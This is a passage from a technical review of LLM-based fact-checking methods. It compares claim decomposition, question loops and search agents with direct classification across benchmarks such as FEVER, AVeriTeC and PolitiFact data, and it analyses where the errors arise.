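Vladika and colleagues report that the step-by-step system beats the pipeline by 4.3, 3.4 and 4.9 points when each system uses its best source. On CoVERT, however, it scores only slightly higher than always giving the same answer. SciFact is the only dataset on which it scores far above both the pipeline and that constant answer.

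Even there, the cause is unclear, because the pipeline's verdict came from DeBERTa and the loop's from GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model. Vladika and colleagues did not test GPT-4o-mini in a single call. The loop's scores depended heavily on the language model. With Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, and web search, the loop scored 73.1 on HealthFC and 80.8 on CoVERT, below the pipeline on both.

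In the loop, the model often asked several detailed questions about one point and left other parts of the claim unchecked. In other cases, it relied on what it remembered even when the evidence contradicted it.

### Political claims with web search

*Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also tested whether a model gives better verdicts when it can search. A language model analysed a claim and could send any number of queries to a second model with web access before returning true or false. The second model was not given the claim, so the first had to break it into queries that made sense by themselves. In the baseline, the same model wrote out its analysis in a single call without searching for evidence. This is a fairer form of direct classification than one without reasoning.

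Tian and colleagues took the political claims from LIAR-New, a set of PolitiFact claims from October 2021 onwards, and reduced its labels to two. They also used FEVER 2.0 for comparison. The scores are macro-F1 in percent.

| Model | LIAR-New, no search | LIAR-New, search | FEVER 2.0, no search | FEVER 2.0, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 58.4 | 57.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52.9 | 58.6 | not reported | not reported |
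| GPT-3.5 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 75.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 58.9 | 71.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.1 | 71.3 | not reported | not reported |

Search helped four of these five models on the political claims. An earlier version of GPT-4 gained 20.5 points, the largest gain in the paper, but it was tested on only 100 claims and the margin of error was very wide. On FEVER 2.0, search made no difference to GPT-4's score and lowered GPT-3.5's by nearly five points. Tian and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned most of these facts from Wikipedia, so the search results added mostly noise.

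The gain on political claims combines the effect of questions with the effect of evidence. A result from Tian and colleagues helps to separate them. Cohere's search model scored 63.9 when given the claim directly, and GPT-3.5 did hardly better, scoring 64.7, when it wrote its own queries and used that model as its search tool. GPT-4 scored 71.7, so good queries or a better final judgement may help, but this comparison also changes the model.

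The system used PolitiFact more than any other site, so some of its evidence contained the answer. With a different search engine, GPT-4 scored 70.3 when PolitiFact was available and 66.9 when Tian and colleagues blocked it. It scored 58.9 without search, so about 30% of the gain from search came from reading PolitiFact. GPT-3.5 scored 60.3 whether or not PolitiFact was blocked.

Several models also did worse with search than without it when the claim did not give its location or speaker. Tian and colleagues suspect that the models had been assuming an American context, usually correctly for this dataset, and that search led them to information about other places. Search made no difference on claims that already contained enough context.

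### How wrong answers add up

ProgramFC's problem with claims joined by "and" gets worse as the number of checks grows. If a verdict depends on five independent answers that are each 90% reliable, all five are right in only about 59% of runs (0.9⁵).

The verdict can still be correct when one of the answers is wrong. The wrong answer may concern a minor point, the verdict agent may detect that it conflicts with the other answers, or the claim may be false for a different reason.

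However, if a claim is supported only when all five answers are "yes", one incorrect "no" is enough to reject a true claim. The table shows the results of this rule on a set of claims in which each false claim has one false part.

| Reliability of each answer | True claims judged correctly | False claims judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 93% | 76% |
| 95% | 77% | 96% | 87% |
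| 97% | 86% | 97% | 92% |

If the multi-step system's answers are 90% reliable, a direct classifier would need only 77% accuracy to beat it on a balanced set of true and false claims. In about 3% of runs on false claims, the system misses the false part but wrongly rejects a true one, so it reaches the right verdict with a wrong explanation.

In practice the answers are not independent. The same model reads the same evidence each time, and a wrong name early in a chain usually makes the answers that depend on it wrong too. When errors cluster like this, more runs have no mistakes, so 59% is probably too low for a true claim.

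RAV's verdict agent can behave as if it followed a strict "and" rule, although RAV has none. In the Ghassan Muhsen run, it described the claim as mostly supported but returned "refutes" because of the small discrepancy in the number of shows. It had only two labels and no way to mark a claim as nearly true.

Newer models give more reliable answers. *FineVerify* (2026) tests a method that checks a proposed answer to a hard search question against each requirement in the question. Human reviewers agreed with 114 of 118 checks by GPT-5-mini (96.6%) and 142 of 148 by Gemini-3-flash (95.9%). If five independent checks each had a 96.6% chance of being right, all five would be right 84% of the time.

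A second figure measures false "no" answers more directly. When the proposed answer was correct, so that every check should have passed, GPT-5-mini passed 94.8% of the checks. At that rate, five independent checks would all pass only 77% of the time. Splitting would therefore still reject some correct answers, though far fewer than at 90% reliability.

### Weak verifiers gain more from splitting

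If splitting only added errors, nobody would do it. The benefit is that each part is easier to check than the whole. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, expressed the trade-off in two formulas:

accuracy without splitting = A(k₀) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(k₁) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r)

Here A is the accuracy of the *verifier*, the model that compares a statement with the evidence. A depends on the complexity of the statement, which is k₀ for the original claim and k₁ for the average part. The error e is the chance that one search returns misleading text. E_r is the same error accumulated over the searches for all the parts, and E_d is the error from splitting the claim.

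In an invented example, e is 3%, E_d is 5% and each claim has three parts, which makes E_r about 9%. With a weak verifier that is 65% accurate on whole claims and 85% on parts, splitting the claims raises the system's accuracy from 63% to 74%. With a strong verifier that is 90% accurate on whole claims and 92% on parts, splitting lowers it from 87% to 80%, because the verifier is only slightly more accurate on the simpler statements.

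The formulas count the verifier's accuracy once, however many parts it checks, so they leave out the compounding described in the previous section and probably overstate the benefit of splitting. Hu and colleagues tested the idea by varying the verifier and the length of the text, but did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent, for three ways of splitting text. WiCE contains sentences from Wikipedia, and FELM contains longer answers from ChatGPT. FactScore produces the most parts, about four per WiCE claim and nine per FELM answer.

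| Verifier and dataset | No splitting | VeriScore | Wice | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, WiCE | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| MiniCheck-7B, WiCE | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B, FELM | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FELM | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On WiCE, splitting claims usually raised the score of the weaker verifier, AlignScore, a little, but lowered that of the stronger one, MiniCheck, by 3 to 9 points. Results on FELM were less consistent. MiniCheck gained about two points from two of the methods, and GPT-4o-mini gained two points with VeriScore but lost seven with FactScore. Both the strength of the verifier and the number of parts a claim is split into matter.

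Hu and colleagues then varied the length of the text directly. They combined one to nine statements from chatbot answers and had GPT-4o split each combination into a set number of parts. For a single statement, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For five statements, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three or four parts and then fell to 0.79 with nine. For nine statements, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six parts and then fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of parts was no larger than the number of statements.

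*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also reports that verifiers do not perform best on the most finely split claims. But splitting too little can cause errors too. Magomere and colleagues found that their system had left some claims with several parts whole and judged them supported when the evidence covered only some of the parts.

Bad splitting caused part of the damage. Hu and colleagues found four types of error in the sub-claims: missing context, vague wording, needless fragments and changes of meaning. In one of their examples, a text mentions concerns about the stealth capabilities of the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet. FactScore turns this into a statement about "the aircraft" without naming it, so a search for that statement could return pages about any aircraft.

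They then had a model check its own sub-claims for these errors and rewrite them. On FELM, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this raised FactScore's balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% without splitting. On political claims from ClaimDecomp, the gain was only half a percentage point.

How a system combines the results also affects how much harm one wrong score can do. The verifiers in these tests score each part between 0 and 1. If the lowest score decides, one mistake is enough to reject a true claim. Hu and colleagues instead accepted a claim if the harmonic mean of its scores was above 0.5. Under this rule, a true claim can survive one moderately low score, but a very low one can still cause it to be rejected. For example, if three parts score 0.9 each and the fourth scores 0.3, the harmonic mean is 0.6 and the claim passes. If the fourth scores 0.2, the mean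 is 0.48 and the claim fails.

Other tests of strong models also found little benefit. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier of that name, reports almost no change in GPT-4's results when the model checked the two to four facts in each claim separately, which multiplied the time and cost by two to four. But all these experiments used statements and two labels, and Hu and colleagues did not test systems that turn the parts into questions. Unlike splitting a sentence, asking questions can help with a chain such as HoVer's, in which one answer supplies the name for the next search.

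### Matching the evidence to each part

Splitting a claim also means deciding which evidence to use for each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 Twitter rumours from five breaking news events, which they split into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim as true, false or unverified and highlighted the smallest set of sentences that justified the label. The evidence came from news articles published within two days of the event, and the system did not search for it.

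Akhter and colleagues had Qwen3-14B, a small open model from 2025, judge each whole claim as true or false, and they varied what it received alongside the claim. With *aligned* evidence, each sub-claim came with the sentences highlighted for it. With *repeated* evidence, the prompt repeated all the evidence for the whole claim after each sub-claim.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
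| The claim and all its evidence, no splitting | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with annotators' labels, repeated evidence | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with annotators' labels, aligned evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, repeated evidence | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without labels, aligned evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with labels predicted by Qwen, repeated evidence | 0.434 |
| Sub-claims with labels predicted by Qwen, aligned evidence | 0.596 |

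Aligned evidence raised macro-F1 from 0.564 to 0.627, a gain that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Repeated evidence raised it to 0.587, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). However, in both cases the model also saw the annotators' verdict on every sub-claim, which a real system wouldn't have, so 0.627 is an upper limit. That is surprisingly low for a model that had the right verdict on each sub-claim, which suggests that combining these verdicts into an overall one is itself hard.

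Without the annotators' labels, aligned evidence scored 0.549, slightly below not splitting the claim. Akhter and colleagues conclude that good evidence for each part isn't enough if the model lacks reliable verdicts on the parts. The score may also be low because the highlighted sentences leave out context that matters for the whole claim.

The rows with predicted labels are closer to practice, because Qwen labelled the sub-claims itself, with a macro-F1 of 0.569, and then used these labels to judge the claim. With repeated evidence, the claim score fell to 0.434, and balanced accuracy was 0.44, which is worse than guessing between two labels. With aligned evidence, the claim score was 0.596, compared with 0.564 without splitting, but that gain is smaller than the variation between runs, and human annotators had still chosen the evidence sentences.

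Akhter and colleagues trained a smaller model, a graph neural network, on the links between tweets and articles. It produced a similar pattern, scoring 0.442 with repeated evidence and 0.584 with aligned evidence. It was much worse than Qwen at labelling sub-claims (0.458 against 0.569), yet its labels led to nearly the same final scores. Akhter and colleagues attribute this to caution, since the network labelled 35% of the sub-claims "unverified" and Qwen 16%, and a missing verdict does less harm than a wrong one. This explanation is only plausible, because the network's result for aligned evidence varied by 0.12 between runs.

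Akhter and colleagues repeated part of the test on two other datasets without sub-claim labels or highlighted evidence. On 1,181 complex claims from MMM-Fact, a collection of fact-checks on many subjects, splitting with repeated evidence lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims from COVID-Fact, the score fell from 0.737 to 0.725, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results come from one model, because Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning version of Phi-4 could not handle the structured prompts. RAV's answer agent also receives all the evidence for every question, as in the repeated condition, but its verdict agent never receives the kind of long, repetitive prompt that accompanied the worst scores.

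### Comparisons with current models

No published test seems to compare a question loop with direct classification on the same current frontier model. The same-model comparisons above use smaller or older models. The newest is Qwen3-14B, and most of the others are from 2023 or 2024.

*EMULATE* (Hong, Luo and Wan, 2025) compares five search-based systems on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The paper's own system, which has separate agents for writing queries, ranking results and judging whether the evidence suffices, reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 or 0.81 on three sets of simple claims. FIRE, the next best, reached 0.76 to 0.78. The test compares ways of organising the search and has no single-call baseline, so it doesn't show whether the multi-step method beats direct classification.

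*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised fact-checking systems with general models on recent claims, including ones with images and videos. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) did better than the specialised systems DEFAME and LOKI, both with and without web search. Because the study compared whole systems, it doesn't show what DEFAME's loop would add to Claude. It also found that models did worse on claims published after their training data ended. On older datasets, a model that classifies claims directly may remember the published verdict and so score higher than it would on a new claim.

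## Do the errors come from the search, the answers or the verdict?

A wrong verdict lowers a system's accuracy score by the same amount whether the system never found the decisive passage or found it and misread it. Developers need to know which happened, because a better search fixes only the first kind of error.

One FEVER claim in Pavlíček and colleagues' tests was that Labor Day is "incapable" of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the right Wikipedia sentence, which states that the holiday honours those contributions. The model concluded in its written reasoning that the sentence refutes the claim, and marked the sentence as refuting, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage was marked as supporting the claim, a rule in the program then changed the verdict to "not enough information". The final answer was wrong, although the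 search and the reading had both worked.

### Following the evidence to the verdict

To locate such errors, Pavlíček and colleagues saved the output of every stage and checked how far the annotators' evidence had travelled:

1. **Store:** does the document collection contain the evidence?
2. **Candidates:** did the search return it, among up to 40 passages?
3. **Packet:** is it among the passages, eight at most, that the system shows to the *judge*, the model call that assigns the verdict?
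4. **Judgement:** did the judge return the right verdict?
5. **Validation:** did the program's rules leave that verdict unchanged?

A FEVER claim can have several alternative sets of annotated evidence sentences, and the evidence counts as complete at a stage if every sentence from at least one set is present. If no set is complete, that doesn't prove the missing sentences caused the error, because the system may have found other passages that also settle the claim.

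The tests used 293 claims (100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC) and one small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. The system checked each claim against a small store and a full store. The small stores contained only evidence that annotators had selected, with 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0 and a separate set of question-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. The full stores contained all of Wikipedia (20.8 million passages) for the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, and 55 million passages of archived web pages for the AVeriTeC claims.

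Pavlíček and colleagues then varied the *search controller*, the part of the system that decides what to search for and when to stop. Their example is an invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it requires three passages, which say that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder and that Alder is in France.

- **Single pass** searches once, using the claim as the query.
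- **The gate** asks the model after each search whether the passages suffice and, if not, which fact is missing. After reading that Mira was born in Alder, it can search for Alder's country. It allows three rounds of searching.
- **The question ledger** writes up to three questions before it searches. It then checks which ones the passages answer and searches once more for each of the others.
- **The dependency controller** plans up to four steps and inserts each answer into the next query, as ProgramFC does. It accepts an answer only if the program can find the model's supporting quotation in the source.
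- **The tool agent** chooses its own actions, as in ReAct, with at most six searches per claim.

These are simplified versions of published designs. Unlike RAV's verdict agent, the judge here reads the source passages, and only the dependency controller also sends the judge its answers. The study therefore tests whether asking questions improves the search, not whether a model should derive its verdict from short answers.

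### When the evidence is easy to find

The table gives accuracy in percent on the small stores. The tool agent chose its own search methods. All the other controllers used a hybrid search, which combines matching words with similarity of meaning.

| Controller | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81.0 | 74.2 | 65.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | 81.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 2.1–2.5 |
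| Question ledger | 81.0 | 69.9 | 64.0 | 4.4–4.6 |
| Dependency controller | 67.0 | 51.6 | 45.0 | 7.9–9.8 |
| Tool agent | 80.0 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 4.3–7.2 |

None of the other controllers beat a single search, although they made about two to nine times as many model calls. This was expected, because a single search had already put the complete evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. For 273 of the 293 claims, the judge received the same input after the gate's searches as after a single search. The small stores serve as a control because any remaining errors must come mostly from later stages.

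The dependency controller was clearly worse. Its plan, each intermediate answer and each quotation had to be in a valid format, and a task counted as wrong if any of them was not. Across three versions of the search, 154 tasks failed this way, although the judge still returned a verdict for each one. The result may be due more to a small model's trouble with strict formats than to a weakness of planning.

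### Wrong verdicts on complete evidence

With a single search, the system got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Of these errors, 62 were on claims with annotated evidence, and the judge had the complete evidence for 56 of those. The most common mistake was to return "not enough information" for a claim that the evidence supported or refuted. This happened on 34 claims, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself chose "not enough information" on 15 of the 33. On the other 18, it chose a different verdict, but a validation rule changed it to "not enough information".

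The rules are there to make sure that a passage stands behind every verdict. They can only change a verdict to "not enough information":

- **Stance alignment** requires at least one passage that the judge marked, with confidence of at least 0.6, as pointing the same way as the verdict.
- **Coverage** requires the judge to report, for a "supported" verdict, that the evidence covers the claim's assertions.
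- **Conflict declaration** allows the verdict "conflicting evidence" if, and only if, the judge marked passages on both sides.
- **Attribution review** applies to claims containing words such as "said" or "declared". A second model call checks whether the passages establish who said what, and when.

| Rule | Verdicts replaced | Correct verdict lost | Wrong verdict corrected | Wrong before and after |
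|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Attribution review caused most of the damage, partly because it runs whenever a claim contains a word from a set list. A claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date triggered it, although the claim doesn't report anyone's statement. The claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" also triggered it, because "states" was treated as a verb.

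On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, which is why the system scored one point lower than always answering "refuted" would have. Pavlíček and colleagues recommend recording the verdict before and after validation, because the final score alone made the judge look too cautious. They don't recommend removing such rules, since a verdict without a supporting passage is of little use to a reader.

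The contradiction in the Labor Day run occurred in five of the 33 abstentions. Each time, the reasoning refuted the claim but the verdict field was "supported". Stance alignment detected the contradiction but could only abstain. If the program had taken the verdict from the passages that the judge had marked, all five would have been right.

Where the judge itself abstained, it often required more explicit evidence than the annotators did. For example, it didn't accept a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. On four AVeriTeC claims, the evidence traced the story to a satirical or fabricated news source, but the judge abstained on the grounds that the passages didn't cover the event itself. On another claim, it didn't divide one count by another to check a percentage. Whether the judge was too strict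 depends on which inferences the labels allow. Claude proposed these finer categories and nobody checked them independently, but the split between 15 abstentions and 18 replaced verdicts comes directly from the saved output.

### Ten judges with the same evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten open models, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, identical packets for the 293 claims. All ten abstained on some of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on the fewest, 17, while the Qwen models with 27 and 122 billion parameters abstained on 37 and 28. The most cautious model abstained on 82. At least seven of the ten models abstained on each of 26 claims.

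The validation rules removed 57 correct verdicts across the ten judge models and corrected 22 wrong ones. Their effect depended on how each model filled in the fields the rules check. One model lost 15 verdicts overall, mostly because it often reported that the evidence covered too little of the claim. Eight of the ten models also gave verdicts that contradicted the marked passages. This happened 27 times, and in 19 of those cases the passages pointed to the right label.

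This comparison shows that the problems aren't limited to one small model. It doesn't show that the abstentions were mistakes, because the researchers didn't check whether these packets contained the complete evidence. They also used an earlier prompt, without attribution review.

### When the evidence is hard to find

With the full stores, single-search accuracy fell by 19.0 points on FEVER, 17.2 on FEVER 2.0 and 29.0 on AVeriTeC. No controller made up the loss, though Pavlíček and colleagues did not run the dependency controller with these stores.

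| Controller | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | about 1 |
| Gate | 65.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Question ledger | 63.0 | 57.0 | 37.0 | about 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 7.7–10.9 |

This time further searching could have helped, because a single search had missed the complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims even though the store contained it. The question ledger changed the evidence given to the judge for about four claims in five, but it completed the evidence for only a few more claims. It corrected 18 verdicts and made 16 correct ones wrong.

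The tool agent searched the most but returned the least of the annotated evidence. Its packets contained all the annotated evidence for 43 FEVER claims and 42 FEVER 2.0 claims, compared with 54 and 55 for a single search. It had found all the evidence for 48 and 50 claims, respectively, but left some of it out of the packets. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and a single search scored 55.7%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.2 to +2.1 points, so the agent is unlikely to improve on a single search by more than about two points.

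The next table sorts the errors of a single search on claims with annotated evidence by the point at which the trail broke.

| Where the trail broke | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store, but not among the candidates | 0 | 28 |
| Among the candidates, but not in the packet | 2 | 3 |
| No valid output | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence in the packet, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
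| Total | 62 | 90 |

The increase comes entirely from AVeriTeC. On the 128 Wikipedia claims with annotated evidence, the system got 101 right with either store. It did worse on the Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", getting 49 of 65 right with the small stores and 14 with all of Wikipedia. The small stores contained nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, so it was easy to abstain. With related pages available, the judge usually returned "supported" or "refuted". Nobody checked whether it was inferring too much from those pages or whether some of the labels were wrong.

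On AVeriTeC, errors came from both the collection and the search. For 60 of the 99 claims with cited pages, the collection lacked at least one page the annotators had cited, so no search could recover all their evidence. But the number of correct verdicts also halved, from 26 to 13, on the other 39 claims, for which the collection had every cited page. The judge received all the cited pages for only six of those 39.

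The small AVeriTeC stores held answers the annotators had written with the verdict in view, while the full stores held raw web pages. Some of the 29-point drop may therefore also come from losing the annotators' help, which a better search couldn't restore.

### Identical requests, different verdicts

Pavlíček and colleagues ran the single search twice on each store, with settings meant to make the model's output repeatable. On the small stores, the judge received identical input for all 293 claims but changed its verdict on 20. On the full stores, it received identical input for all but one claim and changed 32 verdicts. Accuracy on the full stores went from 62.0% to 66.0% on FEVER, from 57.0% to 51.6% on FEVER 2.0 and from 36.0% to 38.0% on AVeriTeC. These shifts are about as large as the differences between controllers.

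One possible cause is that the server reuses stored computations from earlier requests. When the researchers reran the full-store tests with a single loaded copy of the model, identical requests almost always gave the same result. The gate then gained 1.0, 4.3 and 1.0 points on the three datasets. It corrected seven verdicts and turned one correct verdict wrong, a difference that could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). The ledger and the tool agent showed no clear gain. The order of the passages may also matter. On AVeriTeC, accuracy was 65.0% with a step that reorders the passages by relevance and 61.0% without it, although the judge received the same passages for 99 of the 100 claims.

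The study has other limits:

- With about 100 claims per dataset, it can reliably detect only a net difference of roughly 8 to 12 claims, so smaller gains may have gone unnoticed.
- The researchers had used the 293 claims while developing the system. The 714 further claims were new, but they all came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0.
- All the controllers ran on one 9-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model might plan better searches and choose its passages more carefully.
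- The system searched closed collections and never the live web.

### How much better evidence adds

Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when Usmanova and colleagues replaced retrieved evidence with gold evidence. The table shows the gain for each dataset. ClimateCheck pairs social-media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts, and ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with Wikipedia passages.

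| Model | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +16 | +19 | +14 | +20 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | +14 | +18 | +15 | +22 |

Some researchers conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) reports a gap between retrieved and gold evidence for biomedical claims. Language models that returned only a label scored 0.331 with the claim alone, 0.343 with retrieved research abstracts and 0.648 with gold evidence.

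These gains may overstate what a better search could achieve. For AVeriTeC, Usmanova and colleagues also used the annotators' question-answer pairs as gold evidence. For other datasets, they used passages that annotators had marked as supporting or refuting the claim. A claim labelled "not enough information" may have no such passages, and the lack of evidence would then reveal the label.

They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, on 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims. One condition was an agent modelled on FIRE but limited to two keyword searches. It requested the second search for 25% of the AVeriTeC claims and 31% of the ClimateCheck claims. The scores are accuracy in percent.

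| What the model received | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81.0 | 69.1 |
| Three passages from one keyword search | 38.1 | 60.0 |
| The FIRE-style agent's search results | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Gold evidence | 87.3 | 70.9 |

The agent got six more AVeriTeC claims right than the single search did and two fewer on ClimateCheck. Its second search returned eight passages instead of three, so even the AVeriTeC gain may come from reading more text. Claude did far worse on AVeriTeC with either search method than with the claim alone. It may have remembered the published fact-checks, and gold evidence gave it only four more correct verdicts than it reached without any evidence.

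The drop with retrieved passages is probably related to the instructions. Usmanova and colleagues' prompt for the Llama models told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. If Claude had the same instruction, it may have abstained when the search returned irrelevant text, and lost points on claims it could have judged from memory. The keyword search found only about 13% of the annotated AVeriTeC evidence, so this would have happened often.

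This is the closest thing to a comparison between a multi-step method and a single call on a recent frontier model, and the single call did better without evidence. But the agent wrote search queries instead of questions, its search was poor, and the samples were small.

Other evidence points to the verdict stage. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, includes a manual review of 150 errors made by five verifiers. In 54 cases (36%), the search had missed the supporting passage. In 83 (55%), the verifier was too strict, much like Pavlíček and colleagues' judge. The other 13 (9%) were outputs that the program couldn't read. Giving the verifier the full text did not raise accuracy on the parts of the benchmark that need reasoning over scattered evidence or a judgement about partly supported claims.

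### Which of RAV's agents made the mistake?

Shukla and colleagues had three people review 180 of RAV's wrong verdicts and name the agent responsible. RAV had gold evidence, so there was no search to blame. All three reviewers agreed on 105 cases:

| Fault | Share of the 105 cases | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Question agent | 20.0% | 21 |
| Answer agent | 26.7% | 28 |
| Verdict agent | 11.4% | 12 |
| No agent | 41.9% | 44 |

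The reviewers agreed on a faulty agent for only 61 of the 180 errors, about a third. Even with separate agents, the trace is often too unclear for three people to agree on which one failed.

Shukla and colleagues say in their introduction that no agent was at fault in the largest group of errors, but in their results they attribute these errors to insufficient or missing evidence. Both can be true of one case, since an agent can't find evidence that the text doesn't contain, but a wrong dataset label could also produce an error when no agent was at fault. They also report in the results that reviewers found no agent at fault in 62 cases, perhaps because of wrong labels or incomplete evidence. That count doesn't match 41.9% of 105, which is 44.

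The number probably comes from an earlier version. In Shukla and colleagues' July 2025 preprint, the "insufficient evidence" group is 59.05% of the 105 cases, or 62. The preprint attributes 15 of the other errors to the question agent, 25 to the answer agent and 3 to the verdict agent. The published paper moves 18 cases from the "insufficient evidence" group to the agents without explaining why. The verdict agent's share rose fourfold, so the breakdown is only a rough guide.

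Wrong or debatable labels may explain part of the 41.9%. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 errors from their own tests, and both models classed 38% of them as annotation mistakes or debatable cases.

The source of errors also varied by dataset. The question agent made more of the errors on HoVer and FEVEROUS, where claims are more complex, and the answer agent struggled most on Politi-Fact-Only, where relevant facts are sparse. The paper also attributes a higher share of errors on RAWFC and LIAR-RAW to the answer agent, but it presents this as a contrast with Politi-Fact-Only, so the verdict agent may have been intended. A few lines earlier, the paper attributes mistakes with numbers and approximate wording to the answer agent, although its example is a verdict agent error.

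### Is it worth searching more?

Usmanova and colleagues' results are compatible with Pavlíček and colleagues' results because they measure different things. Gold evidence shows how much a system could gain from a perfect search, while the controllers show that a small model gained little by searching the same collection again. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gap between one keyword search and gold evidence on AVeriTeC was 49 points, and the agent closed less than 10 of them. A better collection or better passage ranking might close more of the gap than extra rounds of searching, but neither study tested this directly. RAV's review can't settle the question because RAV never searched, but it shows that many errors remain when a system starts with gold evidence.

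The strongest evidence for adaptive search comes from *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking*, which used GPT-4o, a larger model than Qwen 9B. The table gives the balanced accuracy (percent) of different versions of its system with two labels. All but one version use both a knowledge graph and web search.

| Version | FEVER | HoVer | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
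| Web search only | 79.6 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Both sources, fixed steps | 85.4 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| Both sources, agent chooses the steps | 89.1 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| The same agent with tuned prompts | 91.9 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

Letting the agent choose its steps raised the score on all four datasets, by 3.7 points on FEVER and by 0.8 to 1.6 on the others. Tuning the prompts added another 1.0 to 2.8 points, but the tuning used other claims from FEVER and HoVer, which may favour those two datasets. On AVeriTeC, the final system scored less than a point higher than web search alone. The paper's main results give the full system higher scores on HoVer (72.8) and LIAR-New (81.3) than this comparison does, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

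The researchers did not record which evidence the model had before each verdict. The agent may have found passages that the fixed steps missed, or it may have been better at deciding when it had enough evidence, and the scores alone don't show which.

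## Where do these pipelines fail on political claims?

A pipeline can find the right evidence, answer every question correctly and still give a political claim the wrong label. PolitiFact's ratings also depend on what the speaker left out, and most of the systems described so far check only what the speaker said.

### What the middle ratings mean

PolitiFact rates a statement "true" if it is accurate and nothing significant is missing, and "mostly true" if it is accurate but needs clarification or more information. "Half true" and "mostly false" also depend partly on omissions, and only "false" and "pants on fire" depend on accuracy alone. "Mostly false" replaced "barely true" in July 2011 after readers complained (Selby, 2011, *Introducing, Mostly False*).

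Half-true ratings are common in campaigns. Adair (2012), in *Half-truths fill the air*, reported that PolitiFact had rated 32% of the campaign ads it checked half true, compared with 22% of all its national ratings. False and pants-on-fire ratings made up 18% of the ad ratings and 29% of all national ratings.

The half-true example that Shukla and colleagues print from Politi-Fact-Only is a statement by Mike Gravel, a former US senator, in June 2007. He said that the money squandered in Iraq could have paid for four-year college scholarships for 21 million Americans, and that the country could have hired 7.6 million teachers the previous year. A question loop could check this in five steps:

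1. How much did the war cost? The Congressional Budget Office's conservative estimate was $413 billion.
2. What is the average yearly tuition at a four-year public university? $5,836.
3. Would the war money cover the scholarships? 21 million × $5,836 × 4 = $490.2 billion, so it would not.
4. What is the average teacher's salary? $47,750.
5. Would the war money cover the teachers? 7.6 million × $47,750 = $362.9 billion, so it would.

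The money would have paid for about 17.7 million scholarships or 8.6 million teachers. Gravel's first number was too high and his second was lower than it could have been, so "half true" is a reasonable summary. A system with only two labels that joins the parts with "and", as ProgramFC does, has to refute the claim, and it would give the same label to a claim in which both numbers were invented.

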